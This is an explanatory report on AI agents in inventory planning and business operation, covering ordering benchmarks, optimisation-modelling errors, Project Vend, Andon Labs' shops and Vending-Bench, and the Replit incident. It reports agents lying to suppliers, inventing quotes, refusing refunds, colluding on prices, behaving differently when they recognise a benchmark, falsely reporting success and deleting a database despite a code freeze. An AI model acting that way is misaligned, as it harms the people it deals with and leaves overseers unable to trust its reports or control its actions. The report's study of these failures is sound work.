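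The agents found the optimal policy when demand was constant and the companies were identical, but their policies were far from optimal in the other four scenarios. The gap in the table is the difference between the best possible reward and the agents' reward, divided by the size of the best possible reward.

| Demand | Companies | Best possible reward | Gap with the rule | Gap with past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
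| Constant | Identical | −120 | 0% | 60% |
| Falling | Different | 332 | 115% | 56% |
| Falling | Identical | −45 | 316% | 171% |
| Rising | Different | 242 | 265% | 95% |
| Rising | Identical | −132 | 425% | 74% |
| Average | | | 224% | 91% |

Some of these percentages look large because the best possible reward is small. With falling demand and identical companies, a gap of 316% means the chain lost 187 when it could have lost only 45.

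The scenario that the agents solved suits the rule unusually well, because each company starts with 12 units, which is exactly the rule's target for three periods of demand at 4 units each. Yoshizato and colleagues attribute the other failures to the safety-stock calculation, which relies on past demand and so misses a trend. But the agents had the future demand in their instructions and could have added it up. Instead, they had to "follow strictly" a rule that multiplies an average. Agents given only the description of events, without the rule, had a smaller average gap of 153%.

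In the version with past cases, software stored records from simulated games played by a reinforcement-learning program. Each record held one company's state (including its stock, backlog and incoming deliveries), the order it placed and the reward that followed. Before each decision, the software added up to six records with the most similar states to the agent's instructions, as evidence rather than rules. This cut the average gap from 224% to 91%, although the agents no longer found the optimal policy in the constant scenario.

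The improvement has limits. The reinforcement-learning program that supplied the cases had an average gap of only 43%, so a company that had trained such a program could let it place the orders. When o4-mini reasoned for longer, the average gap with past cases rose from 91% to 151%, partly because agents facing rising demand kept too little stock and then placed sudden large orders. With GPT-5, agents with past cases had a gap of 104%, slightly larger than the 94% of agents with neither the rule nor past cases. Each result comes from only five runs. In most configurations all five gave exactly the same reward, which is surprising given how much agents varied in Long and colleagues' games. The software may have reused stored replies.

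If a rule is good enough to follow strictly, ordinary software can calculate it without a language model. A model may be more useful for writing the rule. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) compared ordering algorithms written by models with established methods. The algorithms from GPT-5.6 Sol came within 0.5% of the best established method on all 26 test problems. They also beat the best tuned method on at least 19 of 20 larger problems in which unmet demand is lost. The older GPT-5.1 did worse. A company can test an algorithm like this on years of past demand before using it to place orders, and engineers can read the code.

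### The collaboration paradox

Even a sensible ordering rule fails if the software around it doesn't move the goods. In *The Collaboration Paradox*, Dhar (2025) simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer whose agents were designed to cooperate through vendor-managed inventory, in which a supplier manages its customer's stock. The manufacturer's agent placed one combined order for itself and the retailer, and the retailer stopped ordering. The manufacturer then kept all the goods in its own warehouse while the retailer ran out. The chain often met less than 5% of customer demand, compared with about 11% when each company followed a fixed rule without AI.

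The paradox arose because Dhar's program contained no step that sent stock from the manufacturer to the retailer. Once Dhar added one, the chain met all demand in a test with a transport disruption. The paper also doesn't show how language models behave. That later test made no live model calls. It used a scripted function in place of the step in which a model would have generated a strategy, and fixed rules in place of a panel of expert reviewers. The experiment is a useful warning about designing a shared ordering system, but it isn't evidence that language models hoard stock. The version without AI is also a weak benchmark, since it left almost nine tenths of demand unmet.

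### How one constraint changes the plan

An optimiser needs three things: the quantities it may choose, a goal such as the lowest cost, and the constraints that a plan must satisfy. The toner company from the earlier example needs 580 cartridges, and at least 80 of them must come from the faster supplier to cover the two-day gap before the usual supplier's delivery. Say the usual supplier charges $50 each and the faster one $56. If x is the order to the usual supplier and y the order to the faster one, the problem is:

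minimise 50x + 56y, where x + y ≥ 580, y ≥ 80 and x ≥ 0

Now suppose the agent rules out negative orders but either leaves out the constraint y ≥ 80 or misreads "at least 80" as "at most 80" and writes y ≤ 80.

| Delivery constraint | Usual supplier | Faster supplier | Cost | On the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: y ≥ 80 | 500 | 80 | $29,480 | Enough stock throughout |
| Omitted | 580 | 0 | $29,000 | Empty for two days |
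| Reversed: y ≤ 80 | 580 | 0 | $29,000 | Empty for two days |

In all three cases, the optimiser returns a plan that is optimal for the problem it received. The faulty plans look $480 cheaper. Omitting a constraint typically has this effect, because it can never raise the lowest possible cost. A manager who compares plans by cost would therefore tend to prefer the faulty one. An order for 580 cartridges from the usual supplier also looks normal. The mistake would be obvious if the agent reversed the first constraint and left out the second, because the cheapest plan would then be to order nothing.

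*OptArgus* (2026) classifies mistakes like these. An agent may minimise a quantity it should maximise, treat a preference as a strict requirement, or turn a strict requirement into a preference that the optimiser can violate to lower the cost. It may also attach a figure to the wrong product or use the wrong unit.

### How often models describe the wrong problem

Error rates depend heavily on the test. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) compared three leading models on nine public collections of optimisation problems. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 99% of the easiest collection and 61% of the hardest. The institute then assembled 131 new problems, most written by experts. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 45% of these and Opus 5.5 solved 44%. A DeepSeek model that the institute had trained for this kind of work reached 51%.

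Retail inventory problems may be harder still. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 190 of them for *ReLoop*, typically with three to five products and interacting limits on storage, shelf life and delivery times. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code that ran and returned a feasible plan in 91.1% of cases, but only 0.5% of its answers were correct. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. In one common mistake, models numbered the weeks of remaining shelf life backwards, so fresh stock expired at once. Both models are several generations old. The scoring was also strict, since for most problems the total cost had to match the reference to within 0.01%. A small error in a holding cost therefore counted as a failure even if it hardly changed the orders. But allowing a 1% difference raised Opus's score only to 26.8%, so most of its wrong answers were off by more than that.

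Agents did much better in *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave eleven models 31 tasks from paid industrial projects. The models ran as coding agents that could test their own plans and ask a simulated client for missing facts. The share of runs that produced a feasible plan ranged from 45% for the weakest model to 88% for Grok 4.6. Feasible plans were on average about as good as those that human experts had delivered to the clients. As in Tso and colleagues' test, most of the shortfall came from plans that broke a constraint. The same model sometimes passed a task in one run and failed it in another.

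The tools and the chance to ask questions probably explain part of the difference, and the scoring explains another part. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any feasible plan in proportion to its quality, while the Shenzhen and ReLoop tests required the correct optimal value. Tools alone don't guarantee an improvement. On the 93 hardest Shenzhen problems, Claude Code raised Opus 5.5's score from 33% to 39%, but OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, slightly lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's. A simpler agent with a set procedure for specifying the problem, checking the numbers and auditing the constraints raised an ordinary DeepSeek model's score from 27% to 49%.

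### Checking the description

When code crashes, the agent can read the error message and try again. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, found that revising code after running it raised average accuracy for each of the 11 fairly small Qwen models they tested, in one case by 49 percentage points. But according to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), error messages help with only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors. The faulty toner problem, for example, produces no error message.

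Lian and colleagues look for missing constraints by changing a figure drastically and solving the problem again. If the 80 cartridges in the toner example become 8,000, the cost rises to $448,000 in the correct version but stays at $29,000 in both faulty ones, which suggests that the constraint is missing or has no effect. However, a language model first has to list the requirements to test, and it may overlook the one it left out of the code. Opus 4.6's score on the retail problems rose from 22.6% to 31.1% with these tests and a step-by-step method for writing the problem, but the whole gain came from the step-by-step method. On a collection of simpler problems, the tests added 4.4 percentage points.

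The tests can also raise false alarms, because a correct problem may have a storage limit so generous that changing it makes little difference. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, rebuilt this kind of test and found that it flagged 54.9% of correct problems. Their own tests flag only behaviour that is impossible in a correct problem, such as a cost that falls when a requirement rises. These tests flagged no correct problems and caught 56.1% of the main types of error. The cost test would miss the faulty toner problem, because its cost stays the same. Li and Hai also show that no test of this kind can detect certain errors, including a constraint that never affects any of the plans tested.

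Reading the mathematics instead of the code is also risky. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compared the mathematics with the code across 3,034 problems and found that they described the same problem in only 43.2% of outputs. Their repair software raised this to 88.2%, but only 40.2% of outputs were then both consistent and correct. If the agent left the two-day gap out of the mathematics, code that matches the mathematics will also leave it out.

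### Systems at Microsoft and JD.com

Microsoft avoids much of this risk by having the language model edit an existing optimisation problem rather than write a whole one. Its cloud business uses an optimiser to decide which supplier should provide new servers, when they should arrive and where in a data centre they should go. Planners often need to know why the optimiser chose a plan, or what a change would cost, and they used to wait days for engineers to find out. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets them ask directly. If a planner asks what it would cost to close a warehouse for a week, the model writes a small change to the existing problem, guided by examples of earlier questions and the code that answered them. The optimiser solves the changed problem, and the system explains the result in words. The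 new plan is used only for comparison, so a wrong answer does not by itself change the plan in use.

The deployed version ran on GPT-4 and handled the most common types of question. It was about 90% accurate, so about one answer in ten was wrong, and a planner may still act on a wrong answer. Answers took minutes, and Microsoft estimated that planners saved around 23% of the time they spent investigating such decisions. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, and they don't explain how they estimated the saving. A second tool cut the time needed to explain monthly changes in demand from about a week to minutes. Simchi-Levi and colleagues were cautious about going further. In their experience, models could describe simple supply chains but not complex industrial ones, and nobody had adequate tools for validating a complete problem written by a model. The error rates from 2026 suggest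 that this is still largely true.

The agent in JD.com's planning assistant instead relies on its own analysis code and the company's existing forecasting functions. Qi and colleagues list optimisation among traditional planning methods, but they don't describe the agent writing a problem for an optimiser. Besides the time savings and better stock availability reported earlier, they report that the share of plans that deviated by less than 5% rose by 22%. They don't say whether this means 22 percentage points or a relative increase of 22%, and this figure has no comparison group either. A separate agent compares daily sales with the plan, looks for reasons for any deviation and recommends corrections.

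The toner company could copy Microsoft's approach. Its planners would write and test the ordering problem once, with both suppliers and a constraint that the shelf must never be empty. When the supplier's email arrives, the agent would change only the delivery time, from five days to nine, and the optimiser would work out both orders. The agent could still misread the email, but a buyer can check one changed figure much more easily than a new set of equations.

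## What went wrong when agents ran whole businesses?

An agent that runs a whole shop sets prices, answers customers and bargains with suppliers. It has more contact with people outside the company than an agent that changes one figure in an ordering problem, and many of those people gain when it makes a mistake. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café since 2025. It also compares new models in a simulated vending business.

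### Project Vend, phase one

The first of these shops to attract wide attention was in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed it for about a month in 2025. It consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web, email wholesalers and talk to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so the agent kept notes on such things as its balance and expected cash flow. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

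Claudius found suppliers of unusual products quickly and reordered when stock ran low, but its pricing was poor. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and sold them at a loss. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out.

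Customers could also persuade Claudius to change its decisions, which they can't do with a reorder rule. They talked it into offering discount codes, then into extending the discounts to other people, and sometimes into giving products away. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

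Language models sometimes invent plausible details, and in a shop these can misdirect money. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an Andon employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

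The episode ended when Claudius wrote in its notes that it had met the security team and learned that it had been modified to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Anthropic does not know what set the episode off or why the agent recovered. For a planner, the invented meeting is arguably more worrying than the claim about the blazer, because the agent used its notes as its memory. A false entry about a delivery or a price would have looked the same as a true one when the agent next read them.

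### Phase two: cost records, procedures and an AI chief executive

Anthropic continued the project with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on this second phase in December, the agent was running two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, but the business still could not reliably profit from even its most popular products.

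The developers had changed much besides the model. The stock system now always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. Claudius also had a customer database, reminders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

They also gave Claudius a procedure for new product requests. In phase one, it tended to reply immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The procedure required it to check both with its research tools before answering. Prices rose and delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes it made.

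The most noticeable addition was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set sales targets, received Claudius's reports and ruled on Claudius's financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Cash approved roughly eight in every nine of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and refused the rest, which numbered more than 100.

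A high approval rate doesn't prove bad judgement, since a shop owes some customers a refund. Still, Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of its chief executive. Someone who looked only at the discount figures would have concluded that the chief executive had helped.

### Why the supervisor shared the shopkeeper's faults

Cash and Claudius shared blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to their running on the same underlying model. A supervisor adds protection only when it is right and the shopkeeper is wrong. Suppose Claudius wrongly agrees to 20 out of 100 requests. If the supervisor also misjudges one request in five, but independently of Claudius, it will let 4 of the 20 mistakes through. If it misjudges the same requests as Claudius, it will let all 20 through. The supervisor is 80% accurate in both cases, so a company could test it on its own, find it reasonably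 good and still get no protection from it.

The two agents nearly agreed to an illegal contract for onions. An engineer asked to buy a large quantity in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent noticed a problem until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958, bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan. The agents could have looked up the law, but they had no reason to search because they didn't suspect a problem.

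Anthropic attributes many of the agents' bad decisions to training that rewards models for being helpful. If that is right, an agent given a job title and stern instructions still has the same inclination to help. The agents could also reinforce each other's behavior. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

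A price check works differently because it brings in a fact that the model did not generate. An agent inclined to please its customer can still see in the stock record that a cube cost more than the customer is offering. But the check in Project Vend was only an instruction, so the agent could have skipped it. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions at the same time, and staff grew tired of pressing for discounts, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from the check. Another agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, did better than the chief executive. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the clothing agent's job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

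None of these changes made the agents hard to fool. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on the chief executive's name, another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius accepted this and eventually announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control. Most shoppers would not try as hard to fool an agent as Anthropic's staff did, but a supplier negotiating a large contract has more to gain and might try harder.

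### A newsroom, a shop and a café

Anthropic next gave the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who tested the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says the agent went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. The reporters were trying to break it, so the result is little evidence of how quickly an ordinary office would have done so.

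Andon Labs' other early customers were also atypical. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. Andon's staff helped with ordering and restocked the machines when an agent asked, for a fee.

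In April 2026, the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. *World's first AI store manager* (2026) reports that the company's agent, Luna, received $100,000, which it used to sign a lease, negotiate with suppliers and hire staff. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that by September the shop was losing money, although its employees were content. A visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers and nothing useful for sale. Many new shops lose money, and without a similar shop run by a human, it is hard to tell how much of the loss Luna caused.

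Luna's handling of its staff is more revealing, because rostering and attendance are ordinary operational planning. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy covering lateness but forgot it, and acted only after someone reminded it. Luna then issued repeated warnings and recommended dismissal. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The problem was that Luna did nothing for weeks, though the headlines focused on the firing. A simple program that counted late arrivals would have flagged the problem after the third or fourth.

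In Stockholm, Andon Labs opened a café run by an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. An order like this can pass every check on price, supplier and budget. Anyone who had stood in the kitchen would have questioned it, but Mona had only its records and messages. The café had taken 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales when Distill Intelligence, a service that tracks company news, summarised its progress. That figure leaves out what the café spent on ingredients, rent and wages. Mona had lost money on one event, which it justified as useful exposure.

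In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) argues that the San Francisco shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. That is harsh, since the experiment has produced some useful failures. But Andon Labs chooses the businesses, runs them, judges the agents and publishes the stories, and it benefits from attention whether an agent succeeds or fails.

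*Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from Andon Labs that was new in December 2026, has models think up their own companies and try to make a profit from real customers. The 15 businesses on display had made 12 sales between them, and all were losing money, with losses of $18 to $503 each and $2,742 in total. Businesses usually spend money before they earn it, so these figures may look quite different in a few months.

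### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives every model the same simulated business. An agent receives $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the test ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the terms after agreeing to them, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

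Scores have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record with $5,478 until Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. Opus 4.7 raised it to $10,937 and Opus 5 to $11,182, and GPT-6 Astra then reached $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best model has reached about a quarter of that figure, which is an estimate and not the result of a person playing through the full year.

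Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Small differences in rank mean little because each score averages only five or six runs. For instance, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, but the leaderboard lists a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5.

A newer model doesn't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422. Its successor, Fable 5.2, ranked twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that describes it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also paid more for its stock because it bargained weakly and placed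 only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices.

### Price-fixing, invented quotes and broken truces

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance. The table shows balances from the solo test and how agents behaved in both versions and in related simulations.

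| Model | Balance, solo test | Suppliers and customers | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Deceived suppliers, lied about a refund | Tried to coordinate prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | No deception found | Less than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier | Proposed it to rivals |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund claims | In all six arena games |
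| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented past prices, refused refunds | None |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices | Refused |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | – | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds | None |

*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 set its record partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund and by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that it falsely presented itself as a loyal customer and invented competing quotes. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a clear improvement in conduct. Opus 4.8 still joined some price cartels and earned less, but the company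 found none of the deceptive tactics that earlier Claude models had used.

The improvement did not carry over to the next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a rival a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the rival's prices. In further simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally collusive. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, but even after adjusting for this, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

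Opus 5 competed in July against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none should sell below $2.15, according to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026). The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. Such agreements rarely last because each agent can earn more by undercutting the others. If 90 customers a day always choose the cheapest machine and the three agents share them equally, each earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. An agent that charges a cent less can earn 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 until the others respond.

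Opus 5 broke agreements 11 times, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed, a Japanese site, reports that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing about it for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

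Despite all this, Opus 5 did not win the competition. It averaged about $7,000 in the arena, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400 and well ahead of Kimi K3's $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest balance, at $11,182, but that is its score from the solo test.

By September, the newest models that Andon Labs tested no longer colluded openly, but they still lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told another supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous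 distributor's prices.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. When Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake, it wrote a policy of hiding them into its notes. An agent consults its notes throughout the year, so one such entry can lead it to repeat a dishonest act routinely.

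Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had access to the true figure, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The rule is sensible because models often misremember prices, and the company publishes extracts so that readers can judge. But the company chooses which extracts to publish, and it wrote the simulation that rewarded the lies.

### Does the instruction to maximise profit explain it?

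The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent that its score depends "solely on your bank account balance", so it gets no credit for honest dealing. One could therefore argue that the models were playing a game by its rules. People who bluff at poker can be honest elsewhere, and no real supplier lost money.

The instruction to make a profit can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because models with the same goal behaved very differently. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied. Opus 5 joined or proposed a cartel in every arena game, while its successor repeatedly rejected the idea. In 2025, Anthropic also told Claudius to make a profit, and that agent gave its stock away. The instruction gives a model a motive, but training seems to determine how the model acts on it.

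The models did not always consider these tactics acceptable. Andon Labs quotes reasoning in which Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed minimum prices anyway. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to persuade it. The company speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm. Another possible explanation is that training covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

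The direct test is to run the same model with an added sentence telling it to obey the law and make no false statements. A simulated year costs about $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so a company could afford to try this before letting an agent negotiate. In the toner example, a buyer who asks an agent only for the lowest price might not expect it to invent an offer from the usual supplier. These results give the buyer good reason to explicitly forbid invented offers and to read some of the agent's emails.

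It is harder to tell whether conduct in a simulation carries over to real business. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation, which suggests that it might treat real customers better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports evidence that points the other way. On a task designed to tempt it into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. Mentioning the benchmark made almost no difference for Fable 5.1. This was a quick test of one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. If the pattern holds, a model that recognises Vending-Bench may behave better there than it would in a real purchasing department.

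Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues in TechFeed's summary of the Opus 5 results that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. Anthropic had reported days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. The two findings don't contradict each other, since Anthropic used its own audit scenarios and Andon Labs used a year of competition for money, and a low rate of deception in one setting is weak evidence about another.

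### Which faults faded and which grew

Newer models mostly avoid the basic mistakes made in the first office shop. Once Claudius had a better model, cost records and a price check, in most weeks it no longer sold at a loss. In the simulation, Grok 4.3 ended its year with $35, less than it started with, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537.

Some other faults have lasted. Agents still gave way to persistent customers after Anthropic upgraded the model and added a supervisor. Luna forgot a rule it had written and waited for someone to prompt it, and Mona's eggs show how little an agent may know about the place it runs. These cases don't show that the models got worse, because running a shop with employees is harder than running a fridge in an office. People still stocked the shelves, helped with orders and rescued agents from bad deals, so a company that leaves this work out of its calculations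 will overestimate its savings.

The agents' treatment of customers has almost reversed. Claudius gave discounts to anyone who asked, whereas Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54 over six arena games, about $1.42 per simulated year. Deception of suppliers declined with Opus 4.8 but returned with Fable 5, and by September a GPT model was also doing it. These faults are harder for an owner to notice than the earlier ones. Selling cubes below cost reduces the bank balance within days, but inventing a quote or ignoring a complaint increases it, so an owner who judges the agent by its profits will see only an improvement.

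## Why do agents act on false information and misuse tools?

Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, made up a payment account, though it had nothing to gain from doing so. Researchers call such invented output hallucination. A reader can ignore a chatbot's false sentence, but an agent can act on one by placing a purchase order. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes this as a shift from text to actions that came about once models began to act over many turns.

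*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) counts an action as a hallucination only if it is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, the history of the run or what the agent currently observes. If the stock database wrongly lists 220 toner cartridges and the agent orders based on that figure, the order is wrong but the agent has not hallucinated, and a stock count would fix the problem. An agent that reads 220 but orders as though the database listed 320 is hallucinating, which a stock count would not fix.

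### Four kinds of hallucinated action

A language model writes text that is likely to follow the text before it. This process does not compare the result with the system of record, so a made-up number in a tool call looks exactly like one the model copied from a record.

The most direct kind of hallucinated action is a tool call with an invented value. Say the toner company's ordering tool requires a supplier number, and the agent never looked it up. The model can still fill the field with a number of the right length. The order then fails if no supplier has that number, or goes to the wrong supplier if one does. The model can also invent prices, contract references and delivery dates, especially when the tool has no option for "unknown".

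An agent can also call a tool that doesn't exist. It might try to speed up a late delivery by calling "expedite_order", a plausible name that isn't on the company's list of tools. The program returns an error, so this kind of mistake usually does the least damage. It may be more common for an agent to call a real tool but refer to something that doesn't exist, as in a well-formed order for an item number that isn't in the catalogue. *StateMirror* (2026) assembled 1,401 hallucinated tool calls from coding agents, and only 49 of them broke the tool's format. In 785 cases the problem was the software component that the agent tried to import, and in 311 it was a file or its location. These calls make up a test set, so the proportions may differ in everyday use.

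A third kind of error comes from acting on information that is out of date or imagined. An agent may read a stock level of 220 at eight in the morning, write to suppliers for four hours and place an order at noon, after 60 cartridges have left the warehouse. The old figure is still in the text it works from, and nothing marks it as out of date. The agent may also plan an order for 100 cartridges, never send it, and later count those 100 as stock on order. It then works from an inventory position of 380 when the true one is 280, so its next order is 100 too small. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent goes wrong here. In a planning hallucination, it makes up a premise while planning. In a perception hallucination, it calls the right tool but misreads, omits or distorts the result.

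Finally, an agent can report work that it didn't do. It generates its closing message like any other text, and a run is likely to end with an account of a finished task. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. One task was to gather research files into a "hub", a feature of the file-storage service Box. Box had opened this feature to outside software only in July 2025, after the training data of most of the models ended. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature called collections and got an empty reply. It then checked the list of collections, found only the default one, and reported success anyway.

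When the researchers added Box's documentation to the instructions, the same model created the hub, added the files and checked the contents. Across all the models, the relevant documentation cut the share of runs with a hallucination by 21.2 percentage points. This suggests that many hallucinations occur because the agent lacks the right documentation. But scores on one service, the project-management tool Linear, fell by 4 points on average when agents had the manuals for all four services at once, although the evidence for this drop is weaker. A language model classified the errors, and the agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the effects.

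### The Replit incident

In July 2025, several of these faults occurred together in one project. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but according to screenshots he posted, the agent ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

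The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. During the same project, the agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people and misreported the results of software tests.

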